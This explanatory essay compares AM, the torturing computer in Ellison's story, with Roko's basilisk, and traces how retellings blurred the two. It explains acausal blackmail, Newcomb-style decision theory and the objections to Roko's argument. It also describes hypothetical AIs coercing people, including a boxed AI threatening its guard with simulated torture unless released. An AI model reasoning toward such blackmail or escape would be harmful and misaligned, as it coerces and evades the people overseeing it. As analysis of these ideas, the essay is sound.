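# Roko's Basilisk and AM from "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream": How Two Torturing Machines Are Confused

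## AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story

AM and Roko's basilisk are imagined machines with a reputation for torturing people endlessly. AM is the conscious military computer in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story by the American writer Harlan Ellison. Roko's basilisk comes from a 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence (AI). It is the argument that a benevolent future AI might punish people who knew it was possible and did not help to create it. The AI in the argument is a superintelligence, far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. People who retell the argument sometimes liken this AI to AM, or give it a character much closer to AM's.

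How closely AM resembles the basilisk depends on what AM does and why, and summaries of the story differ on some of the details. Ellison's story first appeared in the March 1967 issue of the science-fiction magazine *If*. It won the Hugo, one of the genre's main prizes, for best short story, according to the Hugo Awards' *1968 Hugo Awards*. Ellison scripted and co-designed a 1995 computer game based on the story, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, and he also voiced AM.

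### Where AM came from

Almost everything the reader learns about AM's past comes from Gorrister, one of its prisoners. He tells the history beside a small fire inside the machine to keep another prisoner, Benny, from crying. Benny has heard it a thousand times and gets upset if Gorrister doesn't start at the beginning.

In Gorrister's telling, the Cold War became a third world war and kept going. It grew too complex for people to manage, so they sank shafts into the earth and built computers to handle it. There was a Chinese AM, a Russian AM and a "Yankee AM", and the builders kept adding parts until the machinery honeycombed the planet. One day "AM woke up and knew who he was". It linked itself together and began feeding in the data for killing, until only five people were left. It brought those five down into its interior.

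The name AM first stood for Allied Mastercomputer, then for Adaptive Manipulator. After the machine became conscious and linked itself together, people called it an Aggressive Menace, but the warning came too late. The machine itself chose the last meaning, the "am" of "I think, therefore I am". John B. Ower, in *Manacle-Forged Minds*, an article on AM and on HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, also connects the name with God's answer to Moses in Exodus, "I am that I am".

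Later versions fill in this sketch. In a common one, which the 1995 game uses, the American computer wakes first and absorbs the other two. Gorrister does not say this. Ellison gave a slightly different account at 79, in Jensen Toperzer's *Interview with Harlan Ellison* (2013). He described a machine "programmed only to create a war", which turns on its makers once its Russian, Chinese and American parts link up. That makes the extermination sound like a weapon running its program to the end. In the 1967 text, AM kills "in rage, in frenzy". The two accounts are compatible, since an enraged mind built for war would already have the means to wage it, but the rage explains why AM kept five people alive, since a program for winning a war would have had no use for them.

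### The five captives

Ted, the narrator, has spent 109 years inside AM with Gorrister, Benny, a woman named Ellen, and a man AM calls Nimdok because odd sounds amuse it. AM keeps them from ageing and from killing themselves, which one or two of them have tried.

Hunger is their most constant torment. When the story opens, they have not eaten for three days, and their last meal was worms. On the march that follows, AM sends down "manna" that tastes of boiled boar urine. Later they go months without food, in pain that Ted compares to terminal cancer, while AM keeps their bodies going. AM also torments them with spectacles. The prisoners find Gorrister's corpse hanging upside down with its throat cut, and they vomit. Then Gorrister himself walks up and looks at it with them. An enormous bird, which AM has placed under the North Pole, beats its wings and hurls them through miles of corridor.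 AM also nails them to the floor through the soles of their shoes and then stages an earthquake.

AM has also altered them individually. Benny was a brilliant theorist and college professor, and AM has made him half ape and driven him mad. Gorrister was a conscientious objector and peace marcher who planned and worried, and AM has left him unable to care about much. Nimdok goes off alone into the dark for long stretches and comes back white and shaking, and the others never find out what happens to him there. Ted makes ugly claims about what AM did to Ellen's sexual appetites. He also insists that AM never touched his mind, but he says so during a fit of paranoia about the other four that leaves him crying when it passes.

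Ted is an unreliable narrator. Ellison told Toperzer that Ted is psychotic and that anything he reports may be either true or a delusion. This matters for understanding AM's motive, because readers get most of the explanation from Ted.

### Why it tortures them

The exception is a speech by AM itself. While Ted is unconscious after the hurricane, AM enters his mind and plants a stainless steel pillar with neon lettering there. The speech, which is in capitals in the original, includes the line "Let me tell you how much I've come to hate you." AM says that it has 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that if the word "hate" were on every tiny fraction of that length, it would not equal a billionth of the hate AM feels for humans at that instant.

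In the speech, AM describes how strong its hatred is but doesn't explain it. Ted gives the reason directly afterwards, saying AM has just made him understand it. Humans had accidentally given AM a mind, but because it was a machine, it could do nothing with its thinking. It "could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong". The text in later books is more explicit that AM could not use its "creativity", as quoted in LitCharts' *God, Humans, and Free Will*, a study guide to the story. AM therefore killed nearly everyone, found that it was still stuck, and kept five people so that it could continue taking revenge.

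Ellison's explanation agrees with Ted's, which is the best reason to trust Ted here. Ellison told Toperzer that AM has sentience and great powers, and has made itself a universe inside the planet, yet "it can't go anywhere, it can't do anything, it's trapped". He compared it to an unloved child whose family pays it no attention. He said AM keeps the five "for no greater purpose than to torment them".

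Ower argues that a mind that is nothing but self-aware intellect can perceive the world and act on it but can never join it, and knows this. Humans can escape themselves through sex, company, imagination and finally death, but AM can't. In Ower's reading, its contempt for the "weak soft creatures" who made it hides acute envy, and he thinks it envies them most for being able to die. Some of this leans heavily on Freud, but the text supports the envy without his oral and excretory stages. AM mocks the prisoners' bodies constantly, giggles whenever they have sex, and is angriest when four of them die.

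Still, the story leaves AM's hatred partly unexplained. Ted says that all machines have always had an "innate loathing" for their builders, but he doesn't say where it comes from. Susana Martinez-Conde, a neuroscientist writing in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, calls AM's motivation the stickiest point in the story. She points out that consciousness alone may not make a being want anything. A machine that became aware without any emotions built in might not feel like wiping out humanity or doing anything else. Ellison simply gives AM human emotions, and the plot needs them, because without resentment AM would have no reason to keep anybody alive.

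### Nothing to bargain with

As Ted understands it, the torture will never reduce AM's hatred, but it keeps AM "reminded, amused, proficient at hating man". AM isn't using it as a threat to make the victims or onlookers do what it wants. It has killed everyone else, so there are no onlookers, and the five survivors can't give it the freedom of movement or the place among other beings that it lacks.

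Ted says the prisoners may call AM whatever they like and think what they like about it, but it will not tolerate an attempt to escape. When Benny climbs a girder, chanting that he is going to get out, light and sound pour from his eyes until they melt. This resembles discipline and might well deter the others, but the rule against escape serves only to keep them in AM's possession, and obeying it does not improve their treatment. They also have little to escape to. Earlier that day, they notice daylight filtering down from the surface but don't climb up to look, since nothing is left there.

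Cooperating with AM gains the prisoners nothing either. After the hurricane, it appears as a burning bush and tells them they may kill the giant bird if they want to eat. When Nimdok demands weapons, AM provides two crude bows with arrows and a water pistol. The bird's head is as large as a mansion, and the prisoners start the long walk back. The story's main journey ends the same way. Nimdok has had a vision of canned food in some ice caverns, and Ted suspects a trick from the start because AM once tricked them with a frozen elephant in much the same way. They go anyway and find the cans stacked in the snow, but AM has given them nothing to open the cans with.

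Ellison's remarks about God also suggest that nobody can work out how to please AM. He told Toperzer that he modelled AM on the universe as he sees it, random and without mercy, where a person can win the lottery one day and get colon cancer the next.

AM also resents having been made. If it holds humans guilty of anything, it is of building AM, so a person who had refused to help would, if anything, have a better defence than one who had helped. Nobody in the story gets to offer a defence, and Ted says none of the five knows why AM picked them. Ellison confirmed to Toperzer that he never gave a reason. Gorrister, who marched against war and would not fight, comes closest to being a refuser. He suffers along with the professor, and Ellison draws no connection between his politics and his treatment.

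The 1995 game explores why AM chose these five by giving each of them a past. The four men all have something to feel guilty about, while Ellen, an engineer, was raped. Nimdok was a Nazi doctor whose research gave AM the means to prolong and reshape human lives. AM torments him along with the others, even though he contributed about as much to its project as any individual could.

### What AM cannot do

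AM seems close to all-powerful to its captives. At his lowest point, Ted concludes that "If there was a God, the God was AM." AM controls the weather, their food and their sense of how time passes, and it can enter Ted's memories.

In the ice caverns, Benny, mad with hunger and frustration over cans of food he can't open, attacks Gorrister and begins to eat his face. Gorrister's screams bring down icicles from the roof, which stick upright in the snow. Ted, suddenly calm, realizes that AM will let Benny eat but won't let Gorrister die, and that he has a few seconds to act. He drives one icicle into Benny and another through Gorrister's throat. Ellen understands what he is doing and kills Nimdok, and Ted then kills Ellen.

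AM cannot bring Ted's companions back to life. It could sustain them by its strength and skill, Ted says, "but he was not God". The exact limit of its power is somewhat unclear. After the earthquake, angels dropped the "hideously mangled" bodies of Ellen and Nimdok in front of the others, but both were later walking again, Ellen with a limp. AM can therefore repair terrible injuries, and Ellison doesn't explain why it can't repair the ones that killed Ted's companions. LitCharts argues that AM can sustain and manipulate life but not create it, which is hard to reconcile with the giant bird that heaves, breathes and sleeps. Ted's earlier description of the five as immortal "but not indestructible" supports a narrower and safer reading, that AM can hold off death but cannot reverse it.

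AM's second weakness is that it fails to foresee the killings, even though it has been inside Ted's head to inspect the damage of 109 years. This lets Ted act before it can respond. Ower says Ted kills Ellen in the seconds before AM recovers from its shock, and describes the act as a Christ-like self-sacrifice because Ted spends time on her that he might have used to try to kill himself. Ellison called the killings "an act of great mercy" and said that the people who die in the caverns are the only ones who escape.

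Ted survives the other four, and AM roars, dries up the snow and sends locusts, but they stay dead. Some hundreds of years later, by his guess, Ted is a soft, legless, jelly-like thing with no mouth, and AM so distorts his sense of time that one word takes him ten months. AM has left his mind intact, so he remembers all four of the others, and he takes some comfort in having freed them from AM. AM prevents his suicide by giving him a body that cannot run at a wall, hold its breath or pick up a piece of sharp metal, rather than by warning him or threatening him with something worse.

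## Roko's argument and why it was rejected

Roko's argument depends on a threat, which AM has no use for. A LessWrong user called Roko made the argument on 23 July 2010, in a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The post was about donors to the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which worked on making advanced AI safe. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, he had posted the day before about the strain on these donors, some of whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. In the new post he proposed a way to lift the burden, and the threat of punishment was one part of the proposal.

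### The argument step by step

Roko starts by supposing that people build a superintelligence that becomes powerful enough to run the world and is on humanity's side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, called such a machine a friendly AI, one that people could trust to pursue good ends by itself. He proposed that its goal be coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. People on LessWrong were still discussing CEV as a plan in 2010.

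An AI with this goal would care about everyone who died before it existed. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence could presumably save many of them, so the AI would prefer to exist sooner. Donors could help by funding work on existential risks, the dangers that might wipe out humanity before anyone built a friendly AI.

Roko inferred from this the "ominous possibility" that the AI "may have precommitted" to punish everyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action that one may have no reason to take when the time comes. People who expected the punishment would give more, which would make the good outcome more likely.

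The threat applies only to people who were already paying attention to the subject. Those who ignored it would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", while perhaps the less generous half of the people trying to reduce the risks would find it "a living hell". Roko thought that giving more out of fear might not help, because the AI has most reason to threaten people who think this way. He agreed that this would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". He meant that an AI weighing harms against benefits might accept the suffering of a few donors to save a great many lives.

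Retellings often add that the AI punishes simulated copies of its victims, and does so forever. Roko mentions neither detail in the passage where he sets out the threat, though the rest of his post gives some basis for the simulations. In RationalWiki's paraphrase, the AI simulates people to predict what they will do, then punishes the simulations to influence the originals. A summary for the podcast episode *Roko's Basilisk Boogie* also lists "rescue simulations" among Roko's means of escape. He did not use the argument that you might be one of the simulations yourself, which another LessWrong writer, Stuart Armstrong, had posted that February.

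The copies would let the AI punish people who had died long before, but they also weaken the threat. According to RationalWiki's article, the AI would need an enormous amount of information about a dead person, most of which would no longer exist. The threat would also influence only people who regarded the copy's pain as their own. Endless punishment has less support, since "a living hell" has no stated length. Later writers seem to have made it eternal, as in The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, where Roko asks about an AI that "might punish us for eternity".

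Roko wanted the Singularity Institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish the people who had tried to help. Many people also get this wrong and think he was asking for donations. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) corrects them with an exchange from the comments under the post. A commenter named Gerard objected that threats of torture would send a mob to the Institute's gates instead of bringing in money, and Roko agreed, saying he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Bensinger attributes the misreading to a logical error. Roko claimed that if people built this AI, it would punish some of them, and a person who believes that can just as well conclude that nobody should build it.

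Roko also proposed a way for donors to satisfy the AI. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko thought that if the buyer had firmly committed to giving the winnings to AI research, that would count as keeping their side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". He seems to have believed in the threat enough to want to escape it himself, as well as to want a different AI.

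### How a threat could work backwards

Roko's argument depends on acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the blackmailer will do, with no message or physical influence passing between them. An ordinary blackmailer has to tell the victim about the threat, which Roko's AI could not do because it did not exist in 2010, and nothing it did later could change what people had given.

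Whether such a threat makes sense depends on how the AI makes decisions. According to causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers, one should choose the act with the best effects. Its critics often test it on a game between two people who think exactly alike. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which the players sit in separate rooms and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist reasons that her choice can't affect the other player's, and that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the other player does. The other player reasons identically, so both defect and get $1,000 each.

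Under Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. A player who follows this theory knows that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. She can therefore choose only between both cooperating and both defecting, and she cooperates.

LessWrong's wiki page on the basilisk extends this idea across time with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice must choose whether to leave a large sum of money to Bob, a program that somebody will write after she has chosen. If she leaves him the money, he will do things she likes, and if she doesn't, he will do things she dislikes. Alice knows this because she has read his source code. If she is also certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay.

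Suppose Alice doesn't pay, and Bob must decide whether to punish her. If he follows causal decision theory, he won't, because her choice is already made and punishing her would waste resources. Alice could have seen this in his code, so the threat would never have worried her. If he follows timeless decision theory, he treats Alice's reading of his code as a second run of his own reasoning, so whatever he decides now is what she foresaw then. By his reasoning, if he spares her, she could have safely ignored his threat, so he has a reason to punish her.

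Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. A person may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if she didn't. People who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the person should still take both, because the money is already in place. In Roko's argument, the donor plays the predictor and the AI plays the person choosing. The AI accepts the small loss involved in punishing because an accurate predictor would have tried to please an agent that accepts such losses.

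This also explains how an AI that nobody had built could have "precommitted" to anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent following functional decision theory, a later theory along the same lines, doesn't need to commit beforehand, because when the moment comes it does whatever it would have been best to commit to.

A causal AI could not easily turn itself into such an agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers causal agents that can rewrite their own code. Before facing a predictor, these agents would change themselves to do well, but only in problems that begin after the change, because they would regard any prediction based on their earlier code as outside their control. Donors in 2010 made their guesses before the AI existed, so by its own reasoning it would gain nothing from becoming a machine that punished them. Roko therefore needed an AI built from the start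 on something like timeless decision theory. That theory was unfinished, and Yudkowsky's paper on it left the formal algorithm for later.

### A worked example

The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that creating the AI early does 1,000,000 units of good, and that punishing one person does 10 units of harm. Suppose also that the threat makes this person help enough to raise the chance of early creation by 0.001.

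Judged in advance as a policy, the threat gains 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units. It loses at most 10, since the AI punishes the person only if they still give too little. With the other figures unchanged, the policy is worthwhile as long as the threat raises the chance by more than 0.00001.

Once the AI exists, early creation has either happened or not, so punishing the person now loses the AI 10 and gains it nothing. A causal AI considers only this calculation. A timeless AI decides by the value of the policy instead, provided that the person predicted what it would do.

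Now suppose the person ignores threats. The chance of early creation does not rise, so the policy gains nothing, and the AI would still lose 10 by carrying it out. Even a timeless AI has no reason to adopt the policy against this person, because the threat can benefit it only against people who would give in.

### The objections

LessWrong's users mostly rejected the argument at the time, according to both the wiki and Bensinger. RationalWiki's article describes commenters who were convinced enough to complain that reading it had put them in danger. None of the three sources gives the number of users on either side.

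The usual objection was that the AI, once it existed, would have no reason to follow through, because torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources. Yudkowsky made the same point in a 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong's wiki reproduces, but he didn't think it was enough. The objection depends on causal decision theory, which anyone who thinks the identical twins should cooperate has already questioned.

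Yudkowsky put more weight on how little people know about the AI. A blackmailing AI would do best if people believed its threat and it never had to carry it out. In the example above, a bluff that works gains the AI the full 1,000 units and loses it nothing. The AI has a reason to punish only if its victims could have told in advance whether it was bluffing. Alice can tell, because she has read Bob's code. Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he understood, nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to be. This objection seems to me independent of any dispute about decision theory, since every version of the argument needs a victim who can predict the AI accurately.

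The remaining question is how a sensible victim should respond to the threat. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a wealthy AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its code. The researcher has a virus that will cost them both at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the AI would refuse to pay, the researcher would foresee that too and not release the virus, so the AI would lose nothing.

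Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a smaller case. A homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, then sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. If she would pay, the letter comes only when she has no termites, so paying looks like good news. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and only makes her someone from whom the predictor can extract $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she should refuse. The stock-market case is closer to the basilisk, because the letter is more of a trick than a threat and she should also refuse under causal decision theory.

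Yudkowsky had given the same advice in his first reply to Roko, which was to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. A blackmailer might try to get around this by committing to its threat first, leaving the victim to give in or suffer. In a later discussion that was not about the basilisk, Yudkowsky answered a similar worry with a game in which two players split $10 or both get nothing. If the other player insists on $6, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for half. Nobody has proved that timeless decision theory resists blackmail in general, as LessWrong's wiki acknowledges, nor has anyone proved that it gives in.

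Yudkowsky also denied that the AI in the argument could be friendly, or even utilitarian, because torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values. He put the probability of a friendly AI torturing people who had not helped to create it at about zero, and said that if he had expected a design to do this, he would have built a different AI. This answers Roko most directly, because his target was CEV. Nobody has worked out CEV in enough detail to prove what it would recommend. But Roko replaced "what humanity would want" with a sum of lives saved and donors punished, and he gave little reason to think that people who knew more and had thought further would want the donors tortured.

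### What a defender can still say

Someone who still fears the basilisk can answer some of these objections. Punishment could take very few resources if the AI carried it out only in a small, random share of the possible worlds in which it existed. The argument is also simple enough that a human and an AI might both arrive at it without either reading the other's code, and it has frightened people who thought it was silly. A person who decides to refuse only after taking the threat seriously may wonder whether they decided too late.

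Punishing rarely would use fewer resources, but it does not help much, because a threat that the AI rarely carries out is also less frightening. Fear is also weak evidence that the threat works, since the AI needs people to help build it, not just to be afraid. A frightened reader still can't tell an AI that would punish from one that is bluffing. The theories themselves offer a better answer to the worry about refusing too late, because they let an agent adopt the best policy on the spot without having promised anything earlier.

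The objection about rival AIs is more open to doubt. Many different AIs might exist in the future, and if they made conflicting demands, obeying one could mean punishment by another. A defender of Roko's argument can reply that AIs capable of acausal blackmail should also be able to coordinate with each other, but nobody knows enough about such AIs to say whether that is right.

The defence usually also has to replace the AI that carries out humanity's considered wishes with one whose only goal is to exist in as many worlds as possible. That avoids Yudkowsky's point about friendliness, but it abandons Roko's claim that a good AI might carry out the punishment.

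### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's first reply was furious, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers not to think about superintelligences in enough detail to give them a motive for blackmail. He was also reacting to a note in the post that somebody at the Singularity Institute had suffered "terrible nightmares" over the idea. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours. He banned the subject from the forum for more than five years.

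Outsiders took this to mean that he believed the argument. His reply gave them some grounds, since he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil things. But in the same reply he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try it knew enough for the blackmail to work. In 2014 he explained that he had never thought Roko was right about CEV. He had feared someone might find a variant that did work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea. He was treating it as an information hazard, true information that can cause harm if known or spread, in case some version of it turned out to be true. He has since called removing the post "a huge mistake".

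A user first wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011, after the post was deleted. Another commenter had already compared the idea to the "basilisk" in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. Roko left the forum and deleted everything he had posted there. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He still thought the danger was real, and put the odds at something like 1 in 500.

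## Where the two are compared, and how retellings made them alike

After Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post and banned the subject, copies remained elsewhere, but many people heard the argument second-hand. When Rob Bensinger wrote *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* in 2015, he hoped a new page on LessWrong's wiki would make people rely less on "speculation or reconstruction". By then, some writers were describing an AI more like AM than like the one Roko proposed.

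Few of the accounts mentioned AM. Outright claims that the two machines are the same are hard to find, and the clearest is a three-word forum comment. Another comment in the same discussion and a 2026 blog post say the machines are similar, but not that they are the same. Accounts that make the basilisk resemble AM without naming AM are easier to find. Two of these describe an evil AI, and three leave out the basilisk's good intentions. These eight examples are too few to show how common each kind is.

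### Comparisons that name AM

The three-word comment comes from *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter. The member who started it warned readers that they, or perfect simulations of them, might now be "in danger of eternal torture by a Friendly Artificial Intelligence". Fourteen minutes later the user Thorzdad asked, "So...AM, right?", and eight people marked the comment as a favourite. Six minutes after that, Max Power wrote "I have no mouth ...", which thirteen people marked as a favourite.

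Both comments are jokes, and neither user explained what the machines have in common. Thorzdad's question equates them, while Max Power only borrows the start of Ellison's title. Thorzdad was replying to a post that called the AI "friendly" straight after mentioning "eternal torture". Anyone who didn't know that "friendly" was Yudkowsky's technical term could easily have read it as sarcasm.

Other users pictured something like AM without naming it. MartinWisse wrote of "some deranged AI". PenDevil thought a "malevolent AI" would "get straight to the branding irons" rather than make a copy of its victim live through 35 mundane years first. This is a good objection to a machine that tortures for its own satisfaction, but a weaker one to Roko's AI, at least in the version where the AI simulates people to predict what they will do. In that version, the copy has to live an ordinary life and decide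 whether to help before the AI can learn anything from it.

In the same discussion, Rhaomi offered to put the argument "in other words" and quoted a scene about a different AI, which Stuart Armstrong had posted on LessWrong in February 2010. An AI locked in a box tells its guard that it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years unless he lets it out. This AI is trapped, as AM is, but it uses torture to bargain, as Roko's AI does. Unlike Roko's AI, it already exists and can speak to its victim, so he doesn't have to predict its threat. Nobody in the scene suggests that it wants to save lives.

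A user called Fists O'Fury objected that once people start worrying about imaginary punishers, anything they do could offend one. One AI might not want to exist and might punish those who *did* help to create it. Another might just like punishing, so it "punishes everybody". Together, these two come close to AM, which resents having been made and tortures people without offering them a way to avoid it. But Fists O'Fury presented them as separate alternatives to Roko's AI, and the objection only works if they are different from it.

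The most explicit comparison in a published article is in West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a blog post about the fear the basilisk inspires. The blogger finds "definite echoes" of Ellison's story in the basilisk but adds that AM is "non-omniscient" and "has to settle for torturing the last surviving humans", whereas the basilisk can bring back the dead. "Settle for" suggests that both machines want the same thing and that AM is less able to get it. The blogger does not argue for this, and then gives a much older precedent for the idea, a vengeful God who casts people into hell.

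The same post shows how a retelling can replace the AI's threat with a grudge. It opens with a passage by Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who quotes Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. In Chivers's version, the AI offers not to torture a copy of your mind for billions of subjective years if you work to create it as fast as possible. West Coast Stat Views declines to examine how this could influence the past, and then retells it as a story about a being that punishes you forever "for making it angry". Chivers's AI uses torture to get help, but the blogger's AI tortures out of anger, as AM does, although AM is angry at people for building it and the basilisk would be angry at them for not doing so.

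### How the AI lost its good intentions

Roko's AI threatens people so that it can exist sooner and save more lives. Retellings usually keep the powerful machine, the punishment and the victims who knew about the machine, but they are much less reliable about why it would punish anyone.

David Auerbach's 2014 Slate article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", describes an evil AI that resurrects the dead to keep torturing them. The description doesn't suggest that the machine wants to prevent deaths. Resurrection would extend the threat in Roko's argument to donors who had died, but in Auerbach's description it mainly makes the machine crueller and reminiscent of AM, which won't let its prisoners die.

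Lucia (2017) uses the word "malevolent" in an entry for *Encyclopaedia Of The Impossible*, a series on The Ghost In My Machine, a website of strange and scary stories. She writes the entry as a file on a dangerous creature, with headings for its methods and its containment. Her "hypothetical, superhuman, malevolent AI" simulates every human to find out who thought about it and did nothing to create it, then tortures those people forever. The simulations now serve to find the guilty, and the AI's late arrival no longer causes any deaths. She does not say what the AI would gain from having been built sooner.

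Oddly, Lucia keeps the most technical part of the argument. She explains Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory, then adapts the two boxes to the basilisk. Taking Box A means helping to build the AI, while Box B is either empty or holds eternal suffering. A person who takes both boxes gets the suffering, while one who takes only Box B is "presumably safe". Read literally, this setup punishes people who help and spares those who refuse. That is probably a slip, since she also describes the person who suffers as someone who did not help. The mistake is easier to miss because her version gives the AI no particular reason to want help.

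Lucia also makes the idea itself a villain that tries to spread as widely as possible, and she jokes that Yudkowsky's deletion of the post may have been part of its plan. The name "basilisk" encourages this portrayal. On LessWrong, a "basilisk" is any information that endangers the people who hear it, so the name first referred to Roko's argument. Lucia explains this correctly, but many writers now use the name for the AI, as Chivers does when he writes "the Basilisk is saying". The name makes the AI sound evil even before a writer describes its goals, because the basilisk of legend is a serpent that kills with a glance.

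Other writers make the AI frightening without calling it evil. In The Conversation's version, Roko asks what people should do if they are certain that AI will become self-aware and all-powerful. Helping to create it guarantees "our obsolescence", and refusing may bring eternal punishment. Roko himself expected the AI to be good for nearly everyone and feared for the small group it might punish. Certainty also weakens the threat, because if the AI will exist whatever people do, their help can only make it arrive sooner, and this version gives no reason why that would be better.

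The singer Grimes, whose relationship with Elon Musk came out of a shared joke about the basilisk, left out the reason for the punishment. Her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" features a character called Rococo Basilisk, and she explained that an AI was going to torture this character eternally. The name now belongs to the victim, who has done nothing to prompt the torture. The bargain returns in the press release for a later song, "We Appreciate Power". According to the release, "future General AI overlords" will see that listeners have supported them and be less likely to delete the listeners' children. Unlike AM, these overlords reward support, but they show no sign of caring about anybody.

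Albert Burneko's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026) also keeps the bargain. He imagines a "sentient and omnipotent" AI that "could then decide to punish" people who had foreseen it and either refused to help or worked to prevent it. The sensible course would be to help now, for one's own sake and one's descendants'. Burneko does not say why the AI would punish anyone, and by having it "then decide", he removes the part of Roko's argument meant to explain the punishment. Without that part, the AI gains nothing by punishing people, and the most obvious motive left is anger. Burneko does not mention anger, but adding people who opposed the AI makes revenge easier to imagine.

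Burneko mainly objects to the belief that nobody can stop AI. He was responding to two Anthropic engineers who had warned on Twitter that AI might kill everyone, and he complains that people in the industry mostly want to discuss how to build it, not whether to. He calls the basilisk a "deeply evil enticement" to give up on human choice. His complaint only partly applies to Roko, who was also asking how to build an AI, but wanted one that would never make the threat. Defector's readers see only the advice to obey, which is the part of the argument Roko most wanted to make unnecessary.

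Videos are harder to assess without their scripts. The web series The Why Files made an episode about the basilisk in 2026. In the description of *Roko's basilisk* on the television database TheTVDB, an AI of the future can "look back through time", and it punishes anyone who expected it but failed to act. The description mentions neither a benevolent purpose nor AM. It also gives the impression that the nightmares began within hours of the post, but Roko reported somebody's nightmares in the post itself. "Look back through time" suggests that the AI reviews people's past conduct, whereas Roko's argument requires the donors to predict the AI.

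Unlike AM, an evil AI could have a purpose in threatening torture. The blogger Ziz LaSota, whom The New York Times quoted in 2025, wrote that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. These AIs have no good intentions, but the threat could still be useful to them, since frightening her into giving up would remove someone who might stop them. They are very different from Roko's benevolent AI, but her choices still matter to them.

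### Accounts that keep the AI benevolent

The clearest rejection of the likeness comes from RationalWiki, a site with little sympathy for LessWrong. Its article *Roko's basilisk* denies outright that the AI is evil, and lists AM first among AIs that are. The distinction matters because much of the embarrassment for LessWrong was that Roko expected torture from a good AI, whereas an argument that an evil one might torture people would have been unremarkable.

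Kook Science, a wiki about fringe ideas, also includes the AI's reason for making the threat, which the darker versions leave out. Its article *Roko's basilisk* says the threat comes from a "utilitarian moral imperative" and not from "malevolent intention". In this account, every moment without the AI causes unnecessary death and suffering, and the threat is the best way to get people to end the delay. The explanation takes only a couple of sentences, so the darker versions can't have left it out just to save space.

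Some popular accounts also get this right. The popular-science site IFLScience quotes Isabel Millar, who has written on AI and psychoanalysis, calling the AI "paradoxically a benevolent one". Even in the MetaFilter discussion, half an hour after Thorzdad's joke, a user called Monsieur Caution gave the correct version, citing a wiki for the premise that even a beneficent AI would have a moral duty to punish people. The user then suggested that such an AI might prefer to teach and rehabilitate them.

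The science-writing blog Last Word on Nothing mentions some "noodling offshoots" in which the AI invents time travel and seizes people from their own past to torture them. In these versions the AI can physically reach its victims, so nobody has to predict anything. But the blog mainly compares the basilisk to religion, describing it as basically "the deal offered by most religions", in which an "omnipotent, benevolent superintelligence" exists and people are punished for disbelief. West Coast Stat Views also considers God a closer parallel than AM, but the God it describes is vengeful and punishes people for making him angry.

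## What the comparison gets right and what it distorts

To a victim, AM and the basilisk would look much the same. Each has complete power over its victims. In Ellison's story and in many retellings of Roko's argument, the torment never ends, and death offers little hope because AM keeps its captives alive and the basilisk can copy the dead. A victim might reasonably not care whether the machine hated them or was following a policy.

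People can avoid punishment by Roko's AI, but only before it exists. Once it has started punishing someone, that person can no longer give more money, and nothing else they do will improve their treatment. Like Ted, who has nothing AM wants, they cannot bargain. The two machines are therefore most alike during the punishment, which is the only part some people picture.

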